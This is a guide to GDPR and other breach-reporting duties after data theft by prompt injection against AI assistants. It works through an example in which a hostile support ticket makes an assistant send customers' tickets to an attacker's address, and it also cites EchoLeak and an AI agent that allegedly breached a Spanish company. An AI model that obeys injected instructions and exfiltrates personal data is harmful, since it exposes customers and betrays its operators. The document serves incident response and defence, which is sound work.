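EchoLeak could have exposed data at any company using Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Under the GDPR's wording, such a flaw is not in itself a breach, because it hasn't led to any disclosure or access.

An attack that exploits a prompt injection flaw in a vendor's product might leave no trace the customer can see. A customer that learns of such a flaw should find out whether its set-up was vulnerable, for how long, and whether its logs cover the route by which data could have left. If the logs cover that route and show nothing unusual, the customer can record the check and close the case. If they show an unexplained transfer of personal data, it probably has a breach.

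If there are no logs, the GDPR's wording favours not requiring a report, because a theft that was merely possible isn't a known breach. The argument for requiring one is that otherwise the organisations with the worst records would report the least. But every Copilot customer without complete logs would then have had to report EchoLeak, and regulators would have received thousands of reports about thefts that probably never happened. Poor logging can still violate the GDPR, which also requires suitable security measures. The EDPB expects these to include ways of detecting a breach promptly.

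How the researchers tested the flaw also matters. If they used their own accounts and made-up data, they exposed nobody's information. If one of them opened a real customer's record to demonstrate the flaw, that was probably unauthorised access, and so a breach, even if the intention was good. The risk may still be low. The EDPB accepts that a trustworthy recipient reduces the likely harm, and a researcher's written confirmation that the data has been deleted would help. However, a company has less reason to trust a stranger than a long-standing supplier.

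### The two risk tests

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to notify the regulator of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk.

| Likely result for people | Internal record | Regulator | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
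| Risk unlikely | Required | No notice required | No notice required |
| Some risk | Required | Within 72 hours where feasible | No notice required |
| High risk | Required | Within 72 hours where feasible | Without undue delay |

The legal guide *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)* explains that a company must document a breach even if it decides not to notify anyone. The record must cover the facts, the effects and the action taken. It should also include the reasoning behind the decision not to notify and the logs that support it, because a regulator may ask for them.

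The EDPB lists factors for assessing the risk, including how sensitive the data is, how easily someone could identify the people concerned, how many people are affected, and how serious the consequences could be for them. An attacker who used an injection to send data to an outside address probably meant to use it, so the risk is higher than when someone emails data to the wrong colleague. A request for passwords in the injected instruction suggests account takeovers, while a request for invoices suggests payment fraud. But the assistant may have sent more than the instruction requested, so the risk assessment should cover all the data it could have sent.

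A small leak can still be high-risk. Leaking a single ticket that mentions a customer's epilepsy, or gives the new address of someone hiding from a violent partner, could do more harm than leaking 200 complaints about late parcels. The company therefore has to have someone read the exposed tickets, or at least search them for sensitive content, before deciding that customers don't need a warning.

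Article 34 has three exceptions to the duty to tell people, and they offer little help after a typical theft by injection:

- **Protected data.** The controller needn't tell people if encryption or a similar measure made the data unreadable to the thief. Encrypted storage doesn't help here, because the assistant receives the text in readable form and can send it on that way. An attacker's encoding, as in CoSnitch, isn't protection either.
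- **Later action.** The controller needn't tell people if it has since made the high risk unlikely to materialise. Cancelling a stolen password before anyone uses it may achieve this for that password, but not for a medical detail in the same ticket.
- **Disproportionate effort.** The controller can make a public announcement instead of contacting each person. A company that has its customers' email addresses will find it hard to rely on this.

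The regulator can reject the controller's assessment and order it to tell the people affected.

### When the 72 hours begin

The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach, which may be long after the theft. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, the controller may briefly investigate whether a breach occurred before the 72 hours start.

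An egress alert for an unknown address may not be enough to make a company aware of a breach if it can't yet tell what data left. Once someone matches the alert to a session that contained customer tickets and finds an unexplained transfer, the company would find it hard to argue that it was unaware, even if it hasn't identified the injected text or counted the customers. Ignoring an alert for a week is also risky, because a regulator could decide that a timely check would have revealed the breach much earlier.

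Weekends and holidays count towards the 72 hours. A company that reports late must explain the delay.

The GDPR also allows the controller to report in phases, which a company investigating an injection will often need to do because it may be waiting for a supplier's logs. The first report can contain estimates and list the open questions. The EDPB states that there is no penalty for reporting an incident that later turns out not to be a breach. *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (2026), from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, reports that the agency received more than 2,700 breach notifications in 2025 and that a notification doesn't necessarily lead to formal proceedings. If a company has found an unexplained transfer and is unsure whether it contained personal data, reporting early is usually safer.

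Where to report depends on where the company is based. If it has offices in several EU countries, it normally reports a cross-border breach to the regulator of its main establishment. According to the EDPB, a company with no establishment in the EU must notify the regulator in every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them. A US company with 216 affected customers could therefore have to report in a dozen countries.

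### When the supplier discovers the breach

A processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. Article 33 sets no limit in hours and no risk test for this notice, so the processor shouldn't wait until it has worked out how serious the breach is. The controller makes that assessment because it knows whose data it is and what those people could lose.

The EDPB considers the controller aware once the processor has informed it. If a hosting company discovers a theft on Monday and tells its customer on Thursday, the customer's 72 hours normally begin on Thursday. The hosting company may have broken its own duty by waiting, and the people affected have three fewer days to protect themselves. Contracts can prevent this by setting a limit for telling the customer, such as 24 hours. The GDPR already requires the contract to oblige the processor to help the controller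 with breach notifications, so the contract can also name the logs the processor must hand over.

A notice can take days to pass along the chain of companies behind an AI application. After Dragos's findings, OpenRouter notified potentially affected customers, but some of them were probably running applications for other businesses and then had to notify those businesses. A notice containing only "some prompts may have been exposed" isn't much use to the last company in the chain, which needs the dates, models and request identifiers to work out whose data was in those prompts.

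### The support assistant's first report

In the earlier example, the security team found the hostile ticket at 9 a.m. on March 10, 2026. Assume that by then it had also seen an unexplained transfer of customer tickets, so the company became aware at that moment. The deadline is 9 a.m. on Friday, March 13. (A 1971 EU regulation on time limits leaves out the hour in which the event occurs, which could add up to an hour, but nobody should plan around it.)

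By Friday the team has counted at most 216 exposed ticket retrievals, 176 from the 22 sessions with a confirmed transfer and 40 from the five sessions without egress logs. Suppose it has also read the tickets and found that each concerns one customer. If no customer appears twice, the upper limit is 216 customers.

The company doesn't have to resolve the five sessions with missing logs before reporting. It already knows that a breach occurred in the other 22, so those five affect only the size of the breach. The attacker probably has customers' contact details and order descriptions, which are enough to write convincing fraudulent emails. The company can't reasonably call a risk to customers unlikely, so it has to notify the regulator.

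| What Article 33 requires | What the company can state on March 13 | What it can add later |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the breach | A hostile support ticket, submitted on March 3, made an AI assistant send customers' tickets to an outside address | The exact time and content of each transfer |
| People and records | Up to 216 customers and 216 tickets; transfers confirmed in 22 sessions, five sessions unresolved | A corrected total |
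| Contact point | The name and contact details of the data protection officer or another responsible person | Any change of contact |
| Likely consequences | Fraudulent messages that quote real orders; account takeover if a ticket contained a password | Any misuse that comes to light |
| Measures taken or planned | The ticket removed, the exit route blocked, exposed credentials revoked | Permanent changes to the guardrails and the results of testing them |

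The report shouldn't describe 176 customers as confirmed victims, because that figure is also an upper limit. "Up to 216 customers, with the investigation continuing" is accurate and allows for correction. The company can lower the figure to 176 if the missing logs are found and show no transfers in the five sessions, but it must raise the figure if it learns that a session exposed more tickets than the team assumed.

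The report should also separate what the team found in the logs from what it inferred. The regulator can check a finding such as "We found no transfer in 33 sessions with complete egress logs", but "No other customer was affected" is an inference that could prove wrong if data left by a route outside those logs. The regulator doesn't need the full text of the injection, and including it could mislead any AI tool that processes the report.

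### What customers need to know

The duty to tell customers depends on what was in the tickets. Suppose 12 of the 216 contain passwords and three describe medical conditions. Those 15 customers clearly need a warning. The other 201 tickets contain names, addresses and order details, and the company could reasonably judge the risk either way. The EDPB notes that the higher threshold for telling individuals protects them from too many notices, but these customers can act on a warning about fraudulent messages that quote real orders. With only 216 people to contact, it is better to write to all of them.

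Article 34 requires clear and plain language. The notice must describe the breach, name a contact, explain the likely consequences and set out what the company has done or plans to do, including steps to limit the harm. Most customers won't know what "prompt injection" means, so the company could write:

"Between March 3 and March 10, someone misused our automated support system to copy customers' support tickets. Your ticket of February 12 may have been among them. It contained your name, address and a password for your online account. We have reset that password. If you use it anywhere else, please change it there too. Be wary of messages that mention your order and ask for a payment."

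The company would add its contact details and explain that it has closed the route the attacker used. Each customer's notice should list the kinds of data in that customer's own ticket, because customers can't tell which password to change from a general list of everything the attacker might have taken. The notice shouldn't repeat the password or the medical details.

The word "may" is accurate for customers in the five unresolved sessions, and for those in the other 22 if the team couldn't decode the transfers. It would mislead a customer whose ticket the company had identified in the stolen data. "We have no evidence of misuse" also needs care, since a company can rarely observe what an attacker does with a stolen address.

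The 72-hour limit applies to the report to the regulator, and customers may need to hear sooner. If a ticket contained a working password for another company's service, the password's owner should get a warning the same day. The EDPB advises sending a breach notice as a separate message rather than in a newsletter. Leaving out login links is also sensible, because criminals often imitate such notices.

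### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission proposed easier breach reporting in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and focus reporting on higher-risk incidents. The draft text in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated June 22, would require a report to the regulator only if the breach was likely to result in a high risk, a test that now applies only to telling individuals.

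These changes are not yet law, so the 72-hour limit and the lower risk threshold still apply. The Council of the EU announced on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. On November 17, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

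The higher threshold would make a bigger practical difference than the extra day. In the support example, the company would have until March 14 instead of March 13. If none of the tickets contained passwords or health details, it might not have to report at all. Regulators would then hear about fewer small thefts by injection, which could make it harder to notice that one weakness was affecting many companies. Still, the EDPB supports both changes, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

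The Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports across the EU, but the member states want each country to run its own. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council would add an EU-level information point.

Regulators are also working on a common form. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026) was open for public comment until August 5, and its start date was to be decided afterwards. Until regulators adopt it, a company should use its own regulator's form.

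### Other reporting duties

A report under the GDPR doesn't satisfy other laws, as *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* points out, and the reverse is also true. The table summarizes the main duties. Lawyers should check each law's current text before relying on a deadline, particularly in the US, where rules differ by state.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach laws | Unauthorised acquisition of listed personal data, such as a name with a Social Security number; in some states, access is enough | Affected residents; often the state attorney general | Varies: 30 days for residents in California and New York; no fixed number of days in many states |
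| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Breach of unsecured health information at a health provider, an insurer or one of their contractors | Patients and the US health department; also the media if more than 500 residents of one state are affected | 60 days from discovery at most; for fewer than 500 people, the department can receive the report after the end of the year |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule | A cybersecurity incident that a listed company judges to be material | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after that judgment |
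| NIS2, the EU directive on cybersecurity in important sectors | A significant incident at an organisation it covers | The national cybersecurity authority or response team; sometimes users of the service | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance | A major technology incident at a financial firm | The financial regulator; clients whose financial interests are affected | Four hours after classifying the incident as major and within 24 hours of awareness; follow-up reports later |
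| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | The market surveillance authority, from the system's provider | 15 days at most after awareness; less for deaths and some other cases |

The deadlines run from different events. The GDPR deadline starts when the company becomes aware of a breach. The SEC deadline starts when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and the company can't put off that decision without good reason. The HIPAA deadline starts when the breach counts as discovered, which is the first day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. An organisation should log when it received the first alert, when it confirmed a transfer and when it assessed the impact, because each may start a different deadline.

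The laws also differ on cases where no one can prove that data was taken. California's general breach law refers to unauthorised acquisition of data, whereas New York's also covers access. HIPAA presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure of health information is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information was compromised. One factor in that assessment is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the information. If neither has egress logs, a hospital may therefore have to notify patients, while a retailer covered only by California's law could argue that it has no evidence of acquisition.

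In the support assistant example, the 12 passwords could require notices under several state laws that cover login details. Those laws usually wouldn't cover a customer's name and a complaint about a parcel. HIPAA wouldn't apply to an ordinary retailer just because a customer mentioned an illness. If the retailer is publicly traded, the theft of 216 tickets is unlikely to be material by itself, but the theft of a key that opens the whole customer database might be.

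Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, with an early warning due within 24 hours. A flaw that researchers have only demonstrated doesn't count as actively exploited. A business that only uses an assistant isn't its manufacturer, though the supplier may be.

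Chatzitheodorou warns in *Four clocks, one incident* that regulators may treat the first filing as the factual record and judge every later one against it. If a company tells one authority on Tuesday that "no data left" and another on Friday that up to 216 customers may be affected, it will have to explain the difference. One shared list of confirmed facts and open questions, with the time of each update, makes such contradictions less likely. The Coalition for Secure AI's role matrix makes legal and compliance staff accountable for external communications.

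### The AI Act's serious-incident duty

Few data thefts by prompt injection would currently have to be reported under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. The Act counts breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, and data protection is one of those rights, so a leak of personal data could qualify. But the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. An ordinary customer-support assistant would not normally be high-risk.

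The start date has also changed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced in June that members had approved simplification measures. The resulting amendment took effect on July 27 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and the second to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

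It is less clear whether the start date of the reporting duty also moved. Article 73 isn't in the chapter that sets the requirements for high-risk systems, and it was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In practice, it can have little effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. A provider that expects its system to be classified as high-risk should get legal advice instead of assuming that it has no duty to report before December 2027.

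### What regulators have dealt with so far

Two cases from 2026 have attracted attention as the first AI-related data breaches reported to a national regulator, but neither was a prompt injection. In Spain, the reported attacker was an AI agent that allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and reached personal data (Townsend (2026), *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). In Singapore, an employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang used an AI tool to write code that exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses to other recipients. The regulator attributed the exposure to human error (Chee (2026), *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*).

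Spain's regulator also published a 71-page guide to AI agents and data protection in February 2026, which PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic ai* (2026) describes as a technical and legal framework, not an enforcement ruling. Neither the guide nor the two cases contain a regulator's decision on data theft by prompt injection, so organisations have to apply the general rules themselves. The least certain point is whether an assistant has caused a breach if it opened private data on an attacker's instructions but did not send it anywhere.

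## How security and privacy teams divide the work

In the support assistant example, the company's first report to the regulator needs a count of affected sessions, which only the technical staff can produce. It also needs a judgment of how the leak could harm customers, which is the privacy officer's job. If the engineers don't know that the count is due by Friday, they may spend the week on the guardrails instead. The response to such a leak often stalls because nobody has clear authority over detection, containment and repair, according to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*. (CoSAI is short for the Coalition for Secure AI.)

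### What each party knows and decides

| Role | What they know | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | The state of the whole response | When to declare an incident, take the assistant offline and restore it |
| Security analysts | How the attacker got in, where the data went, which credentials are at risk | Which evidence to copy first; whether a log supports a finding |
| AI engineers | How the application builds its context, what its tools can reach | How to close an exit route; which guardrail change to make |
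| Privacy officer | Whose data the assistant handles, and how a leak could harm them | How serious the risk to those people is |
| Lawyer | The laws and contracts that apply, and the chance of a lawsuit | Whether the law requires a notice; which evidence the company must keep |
| Communications staff | How to reach customers, and what they have already heard | The wording of statements, within the agreed facts |
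| Model or software supplier | Logs and settings that the customer can't see | Repairs to its own service |

One person needs the final say on restoring the assistant. *Security Incident Response Criteria* (2015) found through interviews that response teams came into conflict with business units that wanted customer-facing systems back online quickly. Someone also has to be responsible for the inbox for outside reports, so that warnings don't go unanswered as they did at Cline.

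Privacy staff may be hard to find at short notice. *The State of Privacy in 2026* (2026), a survey by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, found that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Of the more than 1,800 respondents, 47% said their technical privacy roles were understaffed. ISACA had approached 47,600 people, according to IDM's *Budget Cuts Hit Privacy Teams Hard*, so only about 4% answered and the figures may not represent the rest. One person would need nearly 11 hours to read the 216 tickets in the support example at three minutes each.

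### CoSAI's role matrix, with privacy added

The Coalition for Secure AI offers a sample matrix of five activities and four roles. R marks whoever does the work, A marks the person who is accountable for it and has the final say, C means consulted, and I means informed. The matrix has no separate column for privacy, so the last column and the last three rows of this table are proposed additions.

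| Activity | Incident commander | AI/ML engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications | Privacy officer (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare incident | A | R | I | I | I |
| Technical investigation | C | A/R | I | I | C |
| Take model offline | A | R | C | I | I |
| External communications | C | I | A | R | C |
| Post-mortem report | A | R | C | C | C |
| Assess risk to people (proposed) | C | C | C | I | A/R |
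| Decide on legal notices (proposed) | C | I | A | C | R |
| Control access to evidence and its deletion (proposed) | C | R | C | I | A |

Putting privacy under "legal and compliance" would mean fewer people on each call, but the incident commander might then hear only one view on whether to warn people. A lawyer's main task is to protect the company, while a privacy officer considers what could happen to its customers, so the two may disagree.

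Where the GDPR requires a data protection officer, that person shouldn't hold the accountable entries, because the law gives the officer an advisory and monitoring role and forbids other duties that conflict with it. A privacy manager can fill the column instead and consult the officer.

The original matrix also has no column for security analysts. It lists the AI engineer as accountable for the technical investigation, so the person who built the assistant may be the one investigating it. Making a security analyst accountable, with the engineer doing part of the work, would avoid that.

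### What each team needs from the others

Information gets lost even when one security shift hands over to another. For *Passing the Baton*, Kent, Tuptuk and Becker (2026) interviewed six incident responders in four countries about these handovers. The responders described missing notes and facts that were out of date within half an hour. Someone joining after three days might have to read six sets of notes.

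The researchers showed the six participants two drafts, a checklist for confirming that a handover was complete and a template for recording the facts. Five preferred the template. The sixth, the only one from an internal response team, preferred the checklist because the team's ticket system already held the details. The sample is tiny and the study didn't cover handovers to privacy staff, but these problems are unlikely to be milder between teams that use different terms.

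A company subject to the GDPR could agree in advance on the arrangements in the table. Hour 0 is when the team confirms that personal data has left the company's systems.

| Fact | From | To | By | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data may have leaked | Security analysts | Privacy officer | An hour after the first alert | Call the privacy officer anyway |
| When the team confirmed the transfer | Incident commander | Lawyer, privacy officer | Hour 1 | Use the earliest time the evidence supports |
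| Passwords and keys in the exposed text | Whoever is reading it | Security analysts | As soon as found | Treat every credential in the context as stolen |
| Identifiers of the exposed tickets | AI engineers | Privacy officer | Hour 24 | Work from the upper limit |
| The supplier's logs | Supplier | Security analysts | Hour 24 | Count those sessions as possible leaks |
| Whose data the tickets contain | Privacy officer | Lawyer, incident commander | Hour 48 | Read a sample and plan for a high risk |
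| Which evidence the company must keep | Lawyer | Manager of the evidence store | Before any deletion | Delete nothing and restrict access |
| Agreed facts and open questions | Lawyer, privacy officer | Communications staff | Before any statement | State only confirmed facts |

With these defaults, one slow answer doesn't delay everything else. If the supplier never replies, the company can still report on time, but with a higher upper limit.

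Kent and colleagues also list "readback", a handover method in which the recipient repeats the information to confirm it. They cite an earlier study that found it in settings such as space mission control and nuclear plants. Readback would help here because a privacy officer may write down "216 customers" when an engineer reports "216 retrievals".

### One shared record

All the teams should work from one record in which each session or ticket has one of three statuses:

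- **Confirmed:** evidence shows that the data reached an outsider.
- **Suspected:** the team can't rule it out.
- **Excluded:** complete logs cover every known exit route and show no transfer.

In the support example, the record might look like this on the second day:

| Item | Status | Reason | Updated (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers in 22 sessions | Confirmed | The egress log shows the attacker's address | March 11, 09:40 |
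| Up to 176 ticket retrievals in those sessions | Suspected | Nobody has decoded the transfers yet | March 11, 09:40 |
| 5 sessions, up to 40 ticket retrievals | Suspected | The egress log is missing | March 11, 13:15 |
| 33 sessions | Excluded | The egress log is complete; the team also checked images and public replies | March 11, 15:20 |

The first two rows are separate because a record with one status per session would turn 176 possible exposures into confirmed ones.

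Using UTC, the international reference time, avoids conversion errors. For example, a company in Berlin might have a supplier whose logs use California time. California was nine hours behind Berlin on March 3, 2026, but only eight hours behind on March 10, because US clocks had gone forward on March 8. A wrong conversion could place a session before the hostile ticket arrived, which would drop that session from the count.

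When someone changes a status, the record should keep the old status and the reason for the change. One of Kent and colleagues' interviewees suggested notes that carry over to each new shift until someone removes them. Such notes would suit open questions. The record should contain ticket identifiers but no ticket text, so that communications staff and the supplier can use it without seeing customers' data.

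### Keeping evidence and limiting personal data

Investigators want to keep full prompts as evidence, while privacy staff want fewer copies of the data the attacker targeted. The GDPR also forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires.

A restricted evidence store can largely satisfy both the security team and the privacy team. The originals go into encrypted storage that no AI assistant can search. Two named investigators can open them, and the store logs each access. Everyone else uses copies with codes in place of names and account numbers. The store has a deletion date, such as 90 days after the case closes, which the lawyer can extend in writing if a lawsuit is likely.

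Routine logging before an incident involves the same trade-off. If the company in the example had kept prompts for only seven days, it would have started losing those from the earliest affected sessions on the day it found the ticket. It could instead keep full prompts for 30 days and the identifiers of documents, tool calls and destinations for a year. It could then still trace an attack that started two months ago to particular sessions, though not to the exact text.

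Under CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), an organisation's governance staff decide whether retention schedules apply to agent session logs, and platform providers should supply settings that can carry out that decision.

Poisoned records cause a similar dispute. Engineers want to delete a poisoned ticket before another session reads it, while investigators need the original. The teams can copy the ticket into the evidence store, record a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), and then delete the original from the live system and search index.

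A customer may ask the company to erase a genuine ticket that has become evidence. The GDPR lets the company refuse to the extent that it needs the ticket for a legal claim. This exception doesn't justify keeping every copy, so the company may still have to remove the ticket from the live system. It can tell the customer when it expects to delete the evidence copy.

### Early notice or certainty

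One argument for waiting is that a company loses trust each time it corrects its figures. Early notice may also alarm people whose data wasn't stolen, and they may ignore the next warning. The argument for early notice is that customers won't know to change a reused password until they learn of the theft, and the company may never find the missing logs.

The teams can settle this by agreeing before any incident on a time, such as hour 48, when the privacy officer will use the upper limit even if some questions remain unresolved. Warnings about exposed passwords are sent without waiting for that time. In the example, the five unresolved sessions account for at most 40 tickets, so some unnecessary warnings would do little harm. The case for waiting is stronger if missing logs leave all 40,000 tickets in doubt and investigators expect to recover those logs the next day.

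### Legal confidentiality or shared findings

In a US lawsuit, the opposing side can demand documents from a breach investigation. The company may be able to withhold them under attorney-client privilege, which covers communications made to obtain legal advice, or work-product protection, which covers material prepared for expected litigation. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire the forensic investigators, and Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response* recommends a three-party agreement for this purpose.

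The concern is reasonable. *Privilege Under Fire*, an article by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes a forensic report that is not protected by legal privilege as a possible "roadmap for plaintiffs". Breach lawsuits have increased sharply since 2020, which Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* links to a California law that lets affected residents claim $100 to $750 each. Privilege is also uncertain, because courts narrowed it in cases from 2020 to 2023 that are listed in a blog post about the Greenberg Traurig article, also titled *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025). The post repeats the lawyers' advice to assume that privilege won't cover communications with a forensic firm.

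Secrecy also has drawbacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied them in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* through 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers whose answers they analysed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

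*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) used the same interviews, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Most of the lawyers accepted that routing communications through them made the work less efficient. Most also believed that companies were as likely to follow spoken recommendations as written ones. Investigators disagreed, and one said that IT directors use written reports to get money for repairs. The interviews mainly describe US practice before AI assistants were common, and they can't show how much these habits weaken security.

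To test a fix after data theft by prompt injection, the engineers need to know what the injected text said, how the data left and why the filter missed the attack.

A workable compromise is to write a factual record of the times, data, causes and repairs for everyone who needs it for the response, and a separate legal memo on liability for only those who need that advice. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues about preparing a separate report, rather than using the privileged one, when the GDPR or HIPAA required documentation.

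A court may order the company to hand over the factual record, so the record should be precise and free of speculation about blame. "The filter did not check retrieved tickets" is more useful to an engineer than "security was inadequate", and gives a plaintiff less to quote. Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law to make response documents confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, and to require companies to disclose specified forensic evidence.

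### What suppliers and customers owe each other

CoSAI's framework works through a case much like the support example, in which an injection gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Under the framework, each component should have exactly one accountable party.

| Party | What CoSAI holds it accountable for | What investigators need from it |
|---|---|---|
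| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to injection; documenting known weaknesses | The model version in use, and any stored copies of prompts |
| Platform provider | Isolation between customers, to limit the damage | Network and execution logs |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and limits on data access | Full prompts, document identifiers, tool calls and results |
| Organisation using the chatbot | Classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may access, response procedures | Permissions, settings and user records from the time of the theft |

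Responsibility is less clear for retrieved documents, where indirect injections often enter. For a ready-made application, CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for these documents, although the customer decides which mailboxes and files to connect. For an application built on a hosted platform, it lists the responsibility as "shared", which departs from its own principle. The contract should therefore state who removes a malicious document from the index and who keeps a copy.

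The contract should also require the supplier to save relevant logs within a few hours of a request, before anyone has settled who was at fault. Other useful terms are a deadline for handing the logs over, a contact who answers at night, and a current list of every company that processes the prompts.

CoSAI suggests asking platform providers for a summary of their penetration tests, their service levels for incidents and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor assesses how controls worked over a period. None of these shows that the provider can find the logs of a particular session. The customer can test that by requesting the logs of a harmless session. A small customer may be unable to negotiate any of these terms, but it can keep its own logs and avoid connecting its most sensitive files.

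A supplier that stores no prompts under zero-retention terms leaves less for a later intruder to steal, but also less for an investigator to examine. If the customer kept no prompts either, it may have to assume that everything the assistant could reach was exposed. The terms don't prove that no copies exist, as Dragos's planted secrets showed. A customer that chooses zero retention should keep its own restricted log and ask whether the terms cover abuse monitoring, temporary caches, connected tools and subcontractors.

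### A joint exercise

ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident, and 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly. More than 3,400 people in audit, governance, security, privacy and technology roles took part. Some may not have known what their engineers could do, but that is also a problem if one of them has to decide whether to halt a system.

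The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, as well as full-team simulations that include regulatory notifications. Teams may learn from a discussion that nobody has the supplier's emergency number, but to find out whether a network block works, they need a practical drill on an isolated copy of the assistant with invented customers.

The organisers plant a hostile ticket and let the assistant send fake data to an address they control. They keep a list of what left and add some obstacles, such as a missing log, a supplier who doesn't answer, or an active token that the management page omits. These measures can be scored, with targets that each organisation should adjust:

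| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Possible target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cut egress | First alert | Harmless test requests fail on every known exit route | 15 minutes |
| Time to involve privacy | First alert | The privacy officer repeats the main facts correctly | 1 hour |
| Time to bound exposure | First alert | The team gives an upper limit that includes every leaked record | 24 hours |
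| Time to prove revocation | The team lists a credential | The issuing service rejects a test request made with it | 1 hour |

If 37 fake tickets leak, an upper limit of 60 passes. A limit of 30 fails, even though it is closer to the true number, because some affected customers would get no warning. A limit of 40,000 would also pass under this rule, so the organisers might require the limit to be no more than twice the true number.

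CoSAI's sample targets are much stricter for stopping an agent. An immediate halt, which the incident commander authorizes, has a target response time of 10 seconds. That is realistic only if engineers have already built and tested the off switch. CoSAI recommends testing human override controls every quarter for agents that work under human approval or supervision, and testing the off switch every month or after each deployment for more autonomous agents.

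After the drill, each missed target needs an owner and a date for another attempt. Deputies should take the main roles in the next drill, because a good first result may have depended on one experienced engineer who could be away during a real theft.
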